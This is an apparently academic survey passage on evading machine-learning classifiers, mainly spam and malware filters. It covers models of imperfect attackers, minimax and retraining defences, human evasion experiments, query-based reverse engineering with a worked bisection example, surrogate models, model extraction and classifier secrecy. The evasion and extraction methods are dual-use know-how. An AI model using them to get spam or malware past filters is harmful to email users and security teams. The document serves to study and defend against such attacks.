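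The aware classifier can still be the better choice here. If it recognises every disguised item, it misses the 38% of items that arrive unaltered, while plain naive Bayes misses the 62% that arrive in disguise. When the attacker can only disguise an item or leave it unaltered, quantal response never puts the unaltered share above one half as long as disguise benefits the attacker. It therefore describes a careless attacker, but not one who habitually skips the work, like the lazy spammer above. That kind of attacker does the aware classifier more harm.

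An attacker who errs in the other direction, by disguising an item at a loss, can do more damage to the defender than an optimal one. Suppose evasion is worth only 5.5, so that using the disguise leaves the attacker 0.5 worse off. An optimal attacker sends the item unaltered and the filter catches it. With λ = 1, the quantal attacker disguises it anyway 38% of the time. The aware classifier leaves this original out of its sum because disguising it is not worthwhile for the attacker. Unless some other original leads to the same disguised item, the classifier passes the disguised item just as naive Bayes would.

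Quantal response has two practical weaknesses. First, the meaning of λ depends on the units of utility, since doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling λ. A defender therefore has to estimate λ from behaviour. Second, the predictions depend on which actions the modeller lists. If the attacker in the first example chooses among all eight combinations of the three possible changes, the share of unaltered attacks drops from 38% to 25%. The attacker uses the cheapest disguise 41% of the time and two more expensive disguises that also work about 30% of the time.

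### Defences that are safe against weaker attackers

A minimax defence does not predict what the attacker will do. The defender only sets a limit on it. Let N(x) be the set of all versions of a malicious item x that the attacker could send, including x itself. The defender then chooses the classifier f as follows:

minimise over f: the sum over benign items of loss(f(x), −) + the sum over malicious items of the largest loss(f(x'), +) for any x' in N(x).

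An attacker who sends any x' in N(x) cannot cause a loss greater than the largest loss over N(x). This guarantee holds even if the attacker is lazy, careless or overspending.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys several results of this kind from strategic classification. A learning method by Chen and colleagues, for instance, assumes only that people move their features by no more than a distance δ. Lechner and colleagues let people use any feasible alteration that fools the classifier, even if it is not the best one.

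Retraining on simulated attacks also avoids the lazy-attacker failure, for a simpler reason. In an early study of the method, *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) add disguised items to the training data but keep the originals, so the classifier still learns from unaltered spam. They warn that removing or reweighting the added items to restore the original class balance would invalidate their upper bound on the loss. On test data without attacks, the retrained classifiers never did significantly worse than ordinary ones.

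A minimax defence causes more false positives. Suppose a filter gives each message a legitimacy score. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/3, and the mean is 1 for legitimate messages and 0 for malicious ones. The two classes are equally common and the two errors equally bad. Without attackers, the best threshold is 0.5. If attackers can raise a message's score by up to 0.5, the minimax threshold is 0.75.

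| Threshold | Legitimate messages marked as malicious | Malicious messages passed if nobody alters them | Malicious messages passed under the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 22.7% | 1.2% | 22.7% |

With the higher threshold, no attacker within the limit can get more than 22.7% of malicious messages through, and lazy ones get almost none through. But even if nobody attacks, the filter marks 22.7% of legitimate messages, more than three times as many as before.

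*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) proves a related result for people who want a favourable decision based on a single score. It covers populations in which nobody spends more effort or money than acceptance is worth, and anyone accepted at one threshold would also be accepted at a lower one. Under mild further conditions, the most accurate threshold for people who always choose their best response is at least as strict as the most accurate threshold for any other such population. It therefore imposes the highest "social burden", the average amount of effort or money that deserving applicants must spend to be accepted. Legitimate email senders generally do not rewrite their messages to suit a filter, so a spam filter this strict would lose some of their mail instead.

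### People trying to evade a filter

In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) ran what they describe as the first human-subject study of how far real attackers fall short of the optimum. They recruited 265 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, who completed 482 tasks in total. In each task, a subject saw one of ten spam or phishing emails and had 20 attempts to rewrite it so that it passed a filter while staying close to the original. The first five attempts were practice.

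The filter was a naive Bayes classifier that used 500 words and was about 91% accurate. A submission scored 0 if the filter caught it and 100 × e^(−1.5c) if it got through, where c was the cost of the changes, so the unaltered original would have scored 100 if it had passed. After each attempt, subjects learned whether the message had passed and its score. They earned between $1 and $5 per task, depending on their best score.

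Ke and colleagues randomly varied the filter's reliability and the cost function. In one treatment, the filter's output had a 10% chance of being flipped, so that a caught message passed or a passing message counted as caught. One cost function counted every changed word, while the other excluded words replaced with a synonym or a near-identical spelling. Subjects did not know about the flipping or the cost functions.

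Noise made evasion harder. On a scale adjusted for the difficulty of each email, the mean score was 26.87 without noise and 20.29 with it. The difference was larger when substitutions did not count (30.06 against 20.58) than when every change counted (24.02 against 19.98). The filter caught 77% of submissions without noise and 82% with it.

The five-point difference understates the effect on the subjects. If they had written the same messages in both treatments, randomly flipping 10% of the filter's decisions would have lowered the share caught from 77% to about 72% (0.9 × 77% + 0.1 × 23%), because more caught messages would have been released than passing messages blocked. The share was instead 82%, so the underlying classifier must have marked about 90% of the submissions before any flips. The noise evidently kept people from learning how the filter classified messages.

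The pattern over time supports this. In a statistical model of the noisy treatment, a flip on the previous submission multiplied the odds of being caught by more than 20, and each earlier flip by about 1.5. Subjects also explored slightly less with noise, making about 46 edits per submission instead of 48.

The subjects did little that resembled a search for the most efficient disguise. Synonym substitutions, which Dalvi and colleagues had simulated, made up less than 3% of all edits, while replacements that differed by one or two characters, many of them deliberate misspellings, made up more than 45%. They also spent less time on their next attempt after a series of failures and more after an improvement. A rational evader would have reason to do the opposite, since a failed approach needs more rethinking than one that works.

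Some emails were much harder to get past the filter than others. Subjects did worse when the filter used a larger share of an email's words as features. In the same statistical model, ten more percentage points of coverage roughly doubled the odds of being caught. Ke and colleagues conclude that discarding features, a common way to simplify a classifier, can make evasion easier. That conclusion is reasonable, but this part of the evidence comes from only ten emails, which may have differed in other ways too.

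### Two limits of the experiment

Ke and colleagues say that recruiting enough real spammers was infeasible, so they used people with no experience and no tools, who had 20 attempts and at most $5 per task at stake. A professional can run thousands of tests and reuse what works. The confusion that noise caused over 20 attempts might disappear over 2,000, since repeating the same message several times reveals which answers the noise flipped.

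Noise also allows an attack that requires no changes to the email. A subject who knew about the noise could have submitted the original every time. Each of the 15 attempts that counted would have had a 10% chance of passing with a perfect score, giving a 79% chance of at least one success. This strategy would not help against the noise-free filter. A spammer who sends a million identical messages through the noisy filter would get about 100,000 delivered.

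The experiment also did not measure the effect of noise on legitimate mail. A filter that flips 10% of its decisions blocks a tenth of the legitimate messages it would otherwise pass. On the Ling-Spam collection, false positives would rise from 2 to about 243 out of 2,412. With a penalty of 10 for each, the average utility of plain naive Bayes without an attack would fall from about 0.93 to just below zero. The optimal add-words attack only reduced it to 0.66, so this defence would do more harm than the attack. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that noise reduces accuracy and that designers have to balance the two. Their experiment shows that noise confuses inexperienced evaders, which is a narrower finding than their recommendation that filters should include some. A later section covers randomisation as a general defence, including more selective forms of it.

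### Human attacks and automated ones

Ke and colleagues also built a statistical model of their subjects. For each word the filter uses, the model predicts whether a subject will add or remove it, based on the last two submissions, the feedback and the subject's demographic details. Another part of the model predicts whether the subject will replace a deleted word. Simulated subjects scored an average of 29.94 without noise and 20.75 with it, close to the real subjects' scores.

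Li and colleagues used this model in their retraining study. Their method needs a rule that turns an original message into an attack, but the rule need not be optimal. They replaced the automated search with the simulated humans, retrained the classifier on the resulting messages, and tested it on messages real subjects had submitted. The retrained classifier was considerably more robust than the ordinary one, so a defender can prepare for realistic attackers without assuming they choose their best attack.

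They also found that human evaders were much weaker than the automated attacks in the rest of the study, and concluded that testing with automated attacks probably overstates the risk of evasion in many settings.

This comparison favours the automated attacks because the computer searched for weaknesses in the classifier under test. The human subjects had written their messages to get past the naive Bayes filter of the earlier experiment, which Ke and colleagues had trained on a different collection of emails. (Li and colleagues describe that filter as a support vector machine, but Ke and colleagues state that it was naive Bayes.) Some of the human attacks may have failed only because they were written for a different filter. The test also covered only the ten original emails and their rewritten versions.

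With language models, however, human testers did better than automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Those testers attacked the actual target and had more room to invent attacks than someone rewriting a fixed email. Whether people are weaker attackers than automated search depends on who they are, what they are allowed to change and how good the search is, so a defender cannot assume that human attackers will be weak.

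### Noisy response

Most other research on imperfect responses comes from strategic classification, where people change their own features to get a loan, a job or a university place. Jagadeesan and colleagues start from an easily checked prediction of the standard model. If everyone knows the threshold and responds perfectly, each person either keeps their original score or raises it exactly to the threshold, so the scores should show a spike at the threshold and a gap just below it.

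Real data often lack the jump at the cutoff that we would expect if everyone chose their best strategy. Many American lenders used a credit score of 620 as a cutoff for their best loans, yet the distribution of scores looks continuous in a dataset from 2003. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. Scores in New York's school exams jumped at the pass mark while teachers could adjust their own students' results, but the jumps disappeared after reforms largely ended this practice. In a field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues, participants earned a reward if an app classified them as having a high income. Those who saw the app's exact formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but their responses varied widely. Without the formula, many moved in the wrong direction.

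In the noisy response model, each person sees the classifier's parameters with a normally distributed random error of standard deviation σ and responds perfectly to those mistaken values. If the threshold is 620, someone who sees it as 610 raises their score to 610 and fails. Someone who sees it as 630 passes but raises their score 10 points more than necessary. Because the error affects only the score a person aims for, nobody spends more than acceptance is worth to them.

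The model also changes what happens when the decision-maker retrains repeatedly. If everyone responds perfectly, retraining can settle at a stable threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no stable threshold exists if any randomly chosen fraction of the population, however small, never responds. Everyone else just below the threshold moves up to it, so only those who never respond remain there. If the threshold is stricter than the one that suits unaltered data, many of these people deserve acceptance, and the decision-maker gains by lowering it. People then respond to the lower threshold, which gives the decision-maker a reason to raise it again. With noisy response, the range just below the threshold never empties completely, and a stable threshold exists.

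Some of this also applies to spam. In the spam model, legitimate senders never respond to the filter, so the range that spammers leave contains only legitimate mail. The same argument therefore rules out a stable threshold from the start, though one could exist again if spammers' behaviour were smoother. A spammer who has to guess the filter's parameters can also be modelled as aiming at a mistaken version of it.

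The size and direction of attackers' errors may depend on how often they can test an attack. A loan applicant may get one attempt a year, while a spammer can test a message, see it fail and add more words before launching the campaign. Testing removes most cases where the spammer adds too few words but leaves those where the spammer adds more than necessary, which are the ones that get past the 2004 classifier.

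### Biased weighing of features

*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) replaces random error with systematic error. In its model, people know a classifier's feature weights but misjudge the features' relative importance. One version uses a formula from psychology, the Prelec function p(z) = exp(−(−ln z)^γ), in which a smaller γ means a stronger bias. With γ = 0.5 and two features, a person perceives a weight of 0.7 on the first feature as about 0.55, and so puts too little effort into that feature.

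People who do not choose their best response may stop short of the threshold, go beyond it, make changes they do not need, or give up when they could have succeeded. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that these mistakes can harm the decision-maker rather than help. If many of those who fall short are qualified, the decision-maker loses good applicants who would have crossed the threshold had they responded rationally.

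They tested the bias on 100 people, who advised an imaginary relative on how to divide ten hours among parts of a college application. A bar chart showed how much weight an AI system gave each part. When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 participants found an optimal division, but only 6 of 48 did when the weights were unequal. In the unequal case, participants gave the most important part too little time, by an average of 2.13 hours when there were two parts and 4.11 hours when there were four. With four parts, 18 of 24 people spent time on a part that deserved none.

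The harm to the decision-maker does not carry over to spam, because it depends on qualified people needing to alter their features. When only malicious senders alter theirs, every failed attempt benefits a defender whose filter stays fixed. The bias may also be weaker among spammers. Participants in the study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a spammer who spends too much effort on unimportant words will see the messages fail. Even so, a spammer who is wrong about which words matter will choose disguises that the 2004 formula does not predict.

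### Prospect theory

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under uncertainty. Its model combines three departures from rationality. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, by a factor of 2.25 in the main experiments. They judge outcomes against a rough personal reference point, such as how close they think they are to acceptance. They also overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones.

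Loss aversion alone could produce the lazy-attacker failure. In the add-words experiment, success is worth 20 and each added word costs 1. Leaving aside the model's other adjustments, a spammer who weighs costs 2.25 times as heavily as gains will not add nine or more words. The 2004 defender expects spammers to add up to 19. Spam that needs 9 to 19 added words would therefore arrive unaltered, and the aware filter would let it through.

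Lv and colleagues distinguish two ways a classifier trained for rational opponents can fail. In over-defence, it guards against alterations that people do not make, and so it rejects deserving cases. In under-defence, people alter more than is rational, and the classifier does not protect against these larger alterations. The overspending attacker in the quantal response example causes under-defence.

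In experiments on six datasets, classifiers trained for rational behaviour lost between 5.5 and 8.4 percentage points of accuracy when the simulated people followed the psychological model instead. On a spam dataset, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 78.4%. A classifier trained with the psychological model reached 89.3% against people who followed that model and 82.9% against rational people, so training for biased opponents lowered accuracy by only one percentage point when the opponents were rational.

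These comparisons share a weakness with the 2004 spam experiment, because the simulated people followed the same kind of model that the winning classifier had used in training, with somewhat different parameters for different groups. The results show that a classifier benefits from a correct model of its opponent's mistakes, but not that spammers make these mistakes. The training procedure also alters every item in the dataset, including legitimate emails, whereas in the spam model only malicious senders make changes.

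A defender could in principle measure the biases of real attackers. Lv and colleagues estimate the parameters from pairs of original and altered features, using the same exponential choice rule as quantal response. For loan applications, such pairs might come from records made before and after a new rule takes effect. An email provider usually sees only the altered message, so it would have to infer the original before measuring how far the spammer's choice was from the best attack.

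## How an attacker learns about a hidden classifier

The attacker in the 2004 model knows every weight in the filter and can compute the optimal disguise directly. Real attackers usually have to work out what a classifier does by submitting inputs, called queries, and seeing how it labels them. For simple classifiers, this is enough to find a nearly optimal disguise.

### What an attacker may lack

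An attacker may not know which features a classifier uses, what type of model it is, or what data the defender trained it on. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) adds a fourth dimension, leverage, which is the set of features the attacker can change. A malware author might know that a detector uses a file's reputation score, for example, but have no way to raise it. Attackers often have only partial knowledge of a classifier. A commercial malware detector, for instance, may combine a well-known type of model with private training data and some known and some secret features. According to Suciu and colleagues, security companies tend to keep their features secret rather than their algorithms.

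An attacker who knows the type of model may still not know its parameters, such as the weights and threshold of a linear filter, or be able to see its scores. Some services return a probability with each answer, while others return only a label.

An attacker can very easily copy a linear classifier that returns scores. Suppose a naive Bayes filter with n yes-or-no features returned the log-odds of each message. The attacker could send one message and then n variants, each with one feature changed. The differences in score would give the effect of every feature, so n + 1 queries would reveal the whole classifier. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls this kind of method an equation-solving attack. Many commercial services have been vulnerable to it. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Tramèr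 and colleagues showed in 2016 that the confidence values these services returned were enough to copy linear models and decision trees efficiently.

### The reverse-engineering problem

Lowd and Meek consider an attacker who sees only labels. The attacker knows the features, has one malicious and one benign example, and can query any combination of feature values. There is also an ideal item xᵃ, such as the most persuasive version of a spam message, and departing from it costs

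a(x) = the sum over i of aᵢ × |xᵢ − xᵃᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The task is to find an item that the classifier labels benign and that costs at most k times the minimum, the same approximation factor as in the earlier section on computation. Lowd and Meek count a class of classifiers as k-learnable if some algorithm always succeeds with a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two examples.

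The attacker needs to find just one item that suits its purpose and that the classifier labels benign, and need not map the whole boundary between the classes. Even that can be impossible in practice. Suppose a classifier passes only two of the 2ⁿ possible items, and the attacker starts out knowing the one it prefers less. Each query about any other item rules out just that item, so to find the better one the attacker must get lucky or try exponentially many items.

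### Linear classifiers with continuous features

A linear classifier gives no such trouble. Suppose the hidden rule marks an item as malicious when 2x₁ + x₂ > 14. The attacker wants to send (6, 8), which scores 20, and has the benign example (1, 3), which scores 5. Changing x₁ costs 3 per unit and changing x₂ costs 1 per unit, so sending the benign example instead would cost 5 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 20. The attacker sees neither the rule nor the scores, and proceeds as follows:

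1. Find a feature that matters. Starting from (6, 8), the attacker changes one feature at a time to its value in (1, 3). The label flips at (1, 8), so x₁ affects the label. Its weight is positive, because the malicious item has the higher value.
2. Locate the boundary by bisection. Keeping x₂ at 8, the attacker tries x₁ = 3.5 (malicious), 2.25 (benign) and 2.875 (benign), halving the interval each time and closing in on x₁ = 3.
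3. Step back by a known amount. Multiplying all weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no labels, so the attacker can call the weight of x₁ one. The point (2, 8) is then on the benign side by one unit of score.
4. Measure the other weight. From (2, 8), the attacker raises x₂ by 1, 2 and then 4, and bisects once the label flips. The boundary is at x₂ = 10. It takes two units of x₂ to make up one unit of score, so the weight of x₂ is 0.5.
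5. Change the most cost-effective feature. Each unit of cost buys a reduction of 1/3 through x₁ and 1/2 through x₂. The attacker therefore returns to (6, 8), lowers only x₂, and finds the boundary at (6, 2).

The disguise costs 6, compared with 9 for changing x₁ alone. With more features, the attacker repeats step 4 for each of them. Bisection only approximates the boundary, but the number of queries grows logarithmically with the precision. Lowd and Meek prove that the method achieves k = 1 + ε for any ε > 0.

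Changing a single feature works only if that feature can change by the required amount. If x₂ could not fall below 4, the attacker would also have to lower x₁ by 1, for a total cost of 7.

A service that explains its decisions can reveal much more per query. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest item that would have received the other label. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that one such explanation reveals an entire linear model if the measure of distance is differentiable. With straight-line distance, the explanation for (6, 8) would be (3.6, 6.8). The shortest route to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the changes of 2.4 and 1.2 have the same 2:1 ratio as the hidden weights. The explanation also gives the threshold, because it lies on the boundary. If the service instead measures distance as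 the sum of the absolute changes, the number of explanations an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of features.

### Yes-or-no features

Bisection doesn't work on yes-or-no features because they have no intermediate values. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether such a feature can ever affect a linear classifier's label is NP-complete. The attacker can still find a good disguise without learning the weights, as long as every change is equally undesirable to the attacker.

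In this method, the attacker treats the benign example as the ideal message with many changes made to it, and tries to reduce the number of changes. The attacker undoes any change, or replaces any two changes with one new change, if the message still passes afterwards. The attacker stops when neither step works.

The result never has more than twice as many changes as necessary. Suppose the best disguise has m changes and the current one has more than 2m. The most effective change in the best disguise must close at least 1/m of the gap. In the current disguise, removing any one change leaves the gap open, so the remaining changes, of which there are at least 2m, together close less than the whole gap. If the attacker sorts 2m of them into m pairs, at least one pair closes less than 1/m of the gap. Replacing that pair with the most effective change from the best disguise keeps the message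 benign, so the search could not have stopped yet. (If the two disguises share changes, the argument applies to those they do not share.)

The search can still stop before it finds the smallest set of changes. Suppose the gap is 10, two available words lower the score by 5 each, and the current disguise uses three other words that lower it by 3.4 each. Removing one of the three leaves a reduction of 6.8, and replacing two of them with one of the 5-point words gives 8.4. Neither is enough, so the attacker is left with three changes, even though the two 5-point words alone would close the gap.

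### Queries against two spam filters

Lowd and Meek tested this method on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients, and each filter had almost 290,000 features. The simulated attacker could use only the words in one of three lists: a dictionary of 23,000 English words, the 1,000 most common words in the training data, or 1,000 random words. Lowd and Meek ran 1,000 attacks for each filter and word list, and scored each attack by the number of words it changed.

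| Filter | Word list | Changed words, median (maximum) | Median cost relative to optimum | Queries, median (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 (723) | 1.136 | 261,000 (6,472,000) |
| Naive Bayes | Common | 34 (761) | 1.105 | 25,000 (656,000) |
| Naive Bayes | Random | 31 (759) | 1.120 | 23,000 (755,000) |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 (49) | 1.167 | 119,000 (646,000) |
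| Maximum entropy | Common | 12 (72) | 1.108 | 10,000 (95,000) |
| Maximum entropy | Random | 12 (64) | 1.158 | 9,000 (78,000) |

No disguise required more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, well within the guaranteed factor of 2. The table excludes the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a feature that changed the label. Lowd and Meek expect that a real attacker could usually overcome this problem by starting from a different pair of messages.

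An attacker who knew fewer words needed longer disguises but only about a tenth as many queries. That is still many queries for an attacker who has to send each one as an email to a test account. At one message per second, the median dictionary attack on naive Bayes would take three days and the longest 75 days. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and say that an attacker who knows the domain could succeed with far fewer queries.

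### Convex regions

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the result to classifiers whose malicious or benign region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The malicious region is convex if a filter marks a message only when several linear tests all mark it. The benign region is convex if an anomaly detector accepts everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour. Reconstructing a convex boundary can take exponentially many queries, but Nelson and colleagues show that an attacker can evade the classifier without reconstructing the boundary.

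If the malicious region is convex, the attacker searches over costs instead of weights. The items that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal item, and each corner differs from the ideal item in just one feature. If every corner is malicious, convexity makes the whole diamond malicious, so any disguise must cost more than C. If some corner is benign, it is a disguise that costs C. In the two-feature example, all four corners are malicious at C = 4, but the corner (6, 0) is benign at C = 8. The minimum cost of a disguise is therefore between 4 and 8, and the attacker next tests a cost in that range.

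With n features, there are 2n corners to test in each round. If there are 100 features and the attacker knows that the minimum cost is between 1 and 20, getting within 10% of it takes five rounds, or at most 1,000 queries. A refined version needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method does for linear classifiers.

If the benign region is convex, the benign point that requires the least change to the attack need not be at a corner. For this case, Nelson and colleagues use a randomised search, whose number of queries grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. This growth is polynomial, but for 100 features the fifth power is already ten billion. An attacker who does not know whether the benign or the malicious region is convex can run both searches.

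The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on the cost function. If the malicious region is convex and the attacker's cost is straight-line distance, every algorithm needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. With 100 features, the lower bound is 1.3 million queries to get within a factor of 2 of the minimum cost, and more than 10³⁷ to get within 10%.

All these methods assume that the attacker can query any point in feature space. But a spammer has to write an actual email with the right feature values, which may be difficult even when the spammer knows the features. Nelson and colleagues also point out that queries clustered around the ideal item make the attacker's intentions easier to detect.

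### Learnable classifiers can be copied

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, consider an attacker who wants a copy of the whole classifier. Let H be the class of classifiers the defender chooses from, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features. H is efficiently learnable if there is an algorithm that, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs a classifier from H whose error rate is within ε of the lowest possible in H. The same algorithm must do this for any data distribution and any ε and δ above zero, and the number of examples it uses and its running time must be polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

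By the theorem, if H is efficiently learnable, an attacker can efficiently learn a copy of the defender's classifier that, with probability at least 1 − δ, disagrees with it on at most a share ε of items drawn from P. In the proof, the attacker collects items from P with the labels the defender's classifier gives them and runs the defender's learning algorithm on them. The defender's classifier belongs to H and makes no errors on its own labels, so the lowest possible error rate is zero and the copy's error rate is at most ε.

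In experiments on Enron emails, Vorobeychik and Li copied support vector machines, another kind of classifier, more accurately than they copied naive Bayes classifiers. They attribute this to the strength of the learning algorithm, which helps the attacker as much as the defender. They also show that switching randomly between classifiers, a defence covered in the next section, makes copies less accurate.

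The conclusion that reverse engineering is easy in practice depends on three premises. The attacker must know the class H, including its features, which is harder if the features are secret. The attacker also needs enough items from P with the classifier's labels, and query limits make these harder to get. Finally, the classifier must stay the same while the attacker collects the labels.

Even if all this holds, the copy is only accurate on average over P, which may not help with evasion. For example, the classifiers that pass exactly two items are efficiently learnable, because an algorithm can pick the two items that appear most often with a benign label. But if the lower-cost item almost never appears in ordinary data, a copy can be nearly perfect on average without passing it, and the attacker would still need exponentially many queries to find it. Disguised spam may be similarly rare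 in ordinary mail, so a copy that is 99% accurate on ordinary mail could be wrong about most disguises. The theorem therefore does not replace Lowd and Meek's results, which guarantee the cost of a particular disguise.

### Surrogate models

An attacker who does not know the defender's features or type of model can train a surrogate, which is a model that imitates the target classifier. The attacker collects inputs, queries the target for their labels, and trains the surrogate on the answers. The attacker has full access to the surrogate, so any method for finding a disguise against a known classifier will apply to it. An attack transfers if it also works on the target. Testing more disguises on the surrogate takes no further queries to the target.

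In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) measured how closely surrogates imitate image classifiers that return only labels. The target in the table was a neural network that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 97.1% accuracy. The surrogate was a smaller network of a similar design, and both had first been trained on a large general collection of images. The table shows how often the two agreed on new photographs.

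| Images the attacker used for queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own training data | 82.7% | 92.3% | 95.4% |
| Other photographs of the same categories | 73.4% | 86.4% | 91.8% |
| Computer-generated images | 67.1% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

Knowing the target's exact design mattered much less than having suitable data. Compared with a surrogate of a different design, one that shared the target's design agreed with the target slightly less often after 1,000 queries on the original data (81.8%) and slightly more often after 45,000 (96.8%).

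That last surrogate agreed with the target on 98.2% of the photographs the target labelled correctly, but on only 51.4% of those the target mislabelled. This is a drawback for evasion, which succeeds only when the target mislabels an item. The test used ordinary photographs, though, and a surrogate might reproduce errors on deliberately altered ones more or less often.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, also found that high agreement between a surrogate and its target was a poor predictor of successful evasion. Their surrogates for 11 antivirus products agreed with the products on 97.43% of test files on average. Two existing evasion programs that used only the surrogates' verdicts got past the real products in 9% and 21% of cases. An attack that also used the surrogates' predictions of which parts of a file determined the verdict succeeded much more often.

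### How many queries a reconstruction takes

Yang and colleagues used a dataset of 241,070 malicious and benign files. They made an average of 66.53 queries per malware file to find the bytes that affected the verdict, or up to about eight million queries per product. Older surrogate methods, which need only one verdict per file, reached 94.5% to 94.7% agreement on the same data. Most of the extra queries therefore raised agreement by less than three percentage points. The products ran on the researchers' computer and did not limit queries, but an email provider can see and limit the messages a test account receives.

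Recovering a neural network's actual parameters from labels alone takes far more queries. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reconstructed small image classifiers by tracing where the boundary between two labels bends. Each bend marks a point where a unit in the network switches on or off, and enough bends reveal the unit's weights. A network with four hidden layers of 16 units each took about 5.3 billion queries, and one with six such layers took about 106 billion. At 1,000 queries per second, the first attack would take about two months and the second more than three years.

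The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of inputs, and the recovered weights were almost exact. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random inputs rather than images. They also assumed that the attacker knew the number of layers and units and could query any input, and that the network ran at high numerical precision. The attack used roughly 390,000 queries per parameter on the smaller network, which has only about 13,500 parameters. An attacker who only wants to get a message through would do better to use a surrogate or search directly for a disguise.

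### When the classifier changes

Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter remains useful after the defender retrains it. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence from antivirus software, where routine updates alone did little to make their surrogates obsolete. They compared the surrogates, without retraining them, with updated versions of seven products. Average agreement fell from 97.53% to 96.39% after three months and 95.94% after seven. The largest drop was for Windows Defender, from 97.29% to 95.00%.

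This test used the same files throughout, so it does not measure how well the old surrogates would predict verdicts on new malware. The updates also weren't made in response to the researchers' queries. A spam filter that retrains on an attacker's test messages could change its verdicts on exactly the kinds of messages the attacker is testing. Nelson and colleagues list evading a classifier that adapts during the attacker's search as an open problem.

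## Whether secrecy and randomness protect a classifier

Many organisations keep their classifiers secret to stop people from gaming them. The case for doing so rests on three premises:

- An attacker has to know a classifier in order to beat it.
- Secrecy keeps that knowledge from the attacker.
- Attackers who know less succeed less often, and secrecy does not harm honest people.

Most research on this argument concerns people who game a rule, such as loan applicants and students, many of whom deserve a favourable decision. Because spammers never deserve one, some of the conclusions are reversed for them.

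Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, object that knowing a rule is often not enough to game it. Gaming depends on how closely the rule's features track what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. For example, a borrower who learns that a bank rewards punctual repayment has to repay punctually to benefit. Cofone and Strandburg therefore call blanket claims that disclosure leads to gaming "over-blown". *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) adds that concerns about gaming can mask self-serving motives for secrecy. However, spam filters are easy to game by all three tests. Words are only loosely tied to what makes a message spam, spammers can easily change them, and the changes get spam delivered, so the objection gives an email provider little reason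 to publish its filter.

Secret classifiers also tend to become known. Attackers can learn a classifier from its answers, as the previous section described, and so can the public. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project in which volunteers donated their data to help reverse-engineer the secret credit score of the company SCHUFA. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) finds that hiding a fixed classifier can work well while people act alone, but that the advantage disappears once they pool a few observations.

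### The price of opacity

Leaky secrecy might still be worthwhile if it only made gaming less effective. But it can also make a classifier's decisions worse. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

error rate when people respond to their estimate of a hidden classifier − error rate when they respond to the same classifier after publication.

If the price is positive, publishing the classifier would reduce errors.

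Suppose applicants' credit scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those with a score of at least 0 will repay a loan. Raising a score by one point costs 1, and approval is worth 2 more than denial, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 2 points. If the bank publishes a threshold of 2, everyone who will repay can reach it and nobody else will find it worthwhile, so the bank makes no errors.

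Suppose the bank hides the threshold and applicants estimate it at 1.9. This estimate misclassifies only 0.6% of unaltered scores. But applicants who aim for the threshold now stop at 1.9 and fail, and those already between 1.9 and 2 do nothing. The bank therefore rejects everyone with an original score between 0 and 2, who make up 47.7% of all applicants and would all have repaid. An estimate of 2.1 leads to a much lower error rate of 4.0%, because most of these applicants go slightly past the threshold and are accepted, and only those between 0 and 0.1 give up. Small errors in the estimate matter this much because people who respond to a threshold gather right at it.

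Ghalme and colleagues simulated this population, with each applicant learning the rule from a sample of other people's results. The price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when the samples were very small. It levelled off at about 30 points once applicants had around 100 examples, even though their estimates were nearly perfect by then.

They also simulated gaming on 20,222 loan requests from the lending website Prosper, using the site's own risk grades as the true labels. When the rule was published, a classifier designed for strategic applicants nearly matched the 84% accuracy of an ordinary classifier on unaltered data. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples, and by about 4 points even when each had 4,096. With few examples, about half of the deserving applicants were denied loans they would have been approved for under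 the published rule.

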